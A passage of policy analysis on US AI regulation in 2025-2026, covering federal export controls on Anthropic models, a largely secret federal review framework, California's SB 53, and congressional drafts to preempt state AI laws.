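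The legal basis for the export controls may have been weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called the export rules "a strained fit". A person with a chatbot account has only potential access to answers the model hasn't written yet, and the government's export bureau has said that potential access isn't a release of technology. The government could have tried to add the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

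The controls gave Commerce a power that disclosure duties don't. It took two models off the market without having to show that Anthropic had broken a promise, hidden a risk or harmed anyone. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could only have sought a fine, and only after a breach. OpenAI's response suggests that once a government has used such a power, it can get results just by asking.

But the government didn't tell the public what was wrong with the models or what would have made them acceptable. Just Security, a legal analysis site, found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a connection to the company's earlier dispute with the Department of War, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Without published reasons, outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had acted on safety or political grounds.

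The system that followed is also mostly secret. Officials use a classified process to decide which models are powerful enough to cover, so the public can't read the government's thresholds as it can OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for the voluntary reviews but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank considers the system voluntary in name only. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the system.

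Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, including leading Chinese ones. SB 53 has no such exemption, so an American developer that releases a frontier model's weights has the same duties as one that keeps them private.

State disclosure laws could make the federal reviews slightly less secret. A transparency report has to describe how much outside evaluators, who could include government testers, took part in assessing a model. However, a developer could probably redact classified results, so the public might learn that the government had tested a model but not what it found.

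### Would Congress replace the state duties or only remove them?

Congress first considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that contained no federal disclosure duties, so developers could have gone back to choosing what to publish. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill.

The main drafts of 2026 offer something in exchange for preempting state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." Large developers would have a federal duty to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption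 of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

If Congress enacted the draft on 1 March 2027, states couldn't enforce the laws it covers for three years, until March 2030. Illinois would lose at least the first two years of its audits, which start in 2028, and New York's new office would have to stop most of its work within months of starting. By 2030 companies and officials would be used to working under the federal rules, and Congress might find it easier to extend the ban than to let it end.

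A federal duty could still be better than the state ones, depending on its terms. It would apply across the country and spare developers from tracking several deadlines. But a federal law that required companies to publish frameworks but not to follow them would be weaker than SB 53, even if it covered the same topics. If only one federal agency could enforce the law, an administration that disliked it could choose not to, whereas today California can enforce its own law even when New York doesn't act.

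The word "targeting" could also cause disputes. SB 53 plainly targets AI developers, but the Unfair Competition Law that California is using against OpenAI applies to every kind of business, so it might survive. A developer could then escape SB 53's modest fines and still face the broader lawsuit that worries it more.

By September, Senate negotiators were considering stronger federal rules in exchange for overriding state AI laws. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care generally requires reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Like the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks, it would apply regardless of what a company had promised.

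The Senate draft would also give the government a clear legal basis for the kind of intervention it improvised in June. Congress could require officials to publish their criteria, give reasons for blocking a model and let the developer appeal. Without those requirements, the law would still be a stronger check on dangerous models than SB 53, but the public could know less about how that check worked than about the developers' own frameworks.
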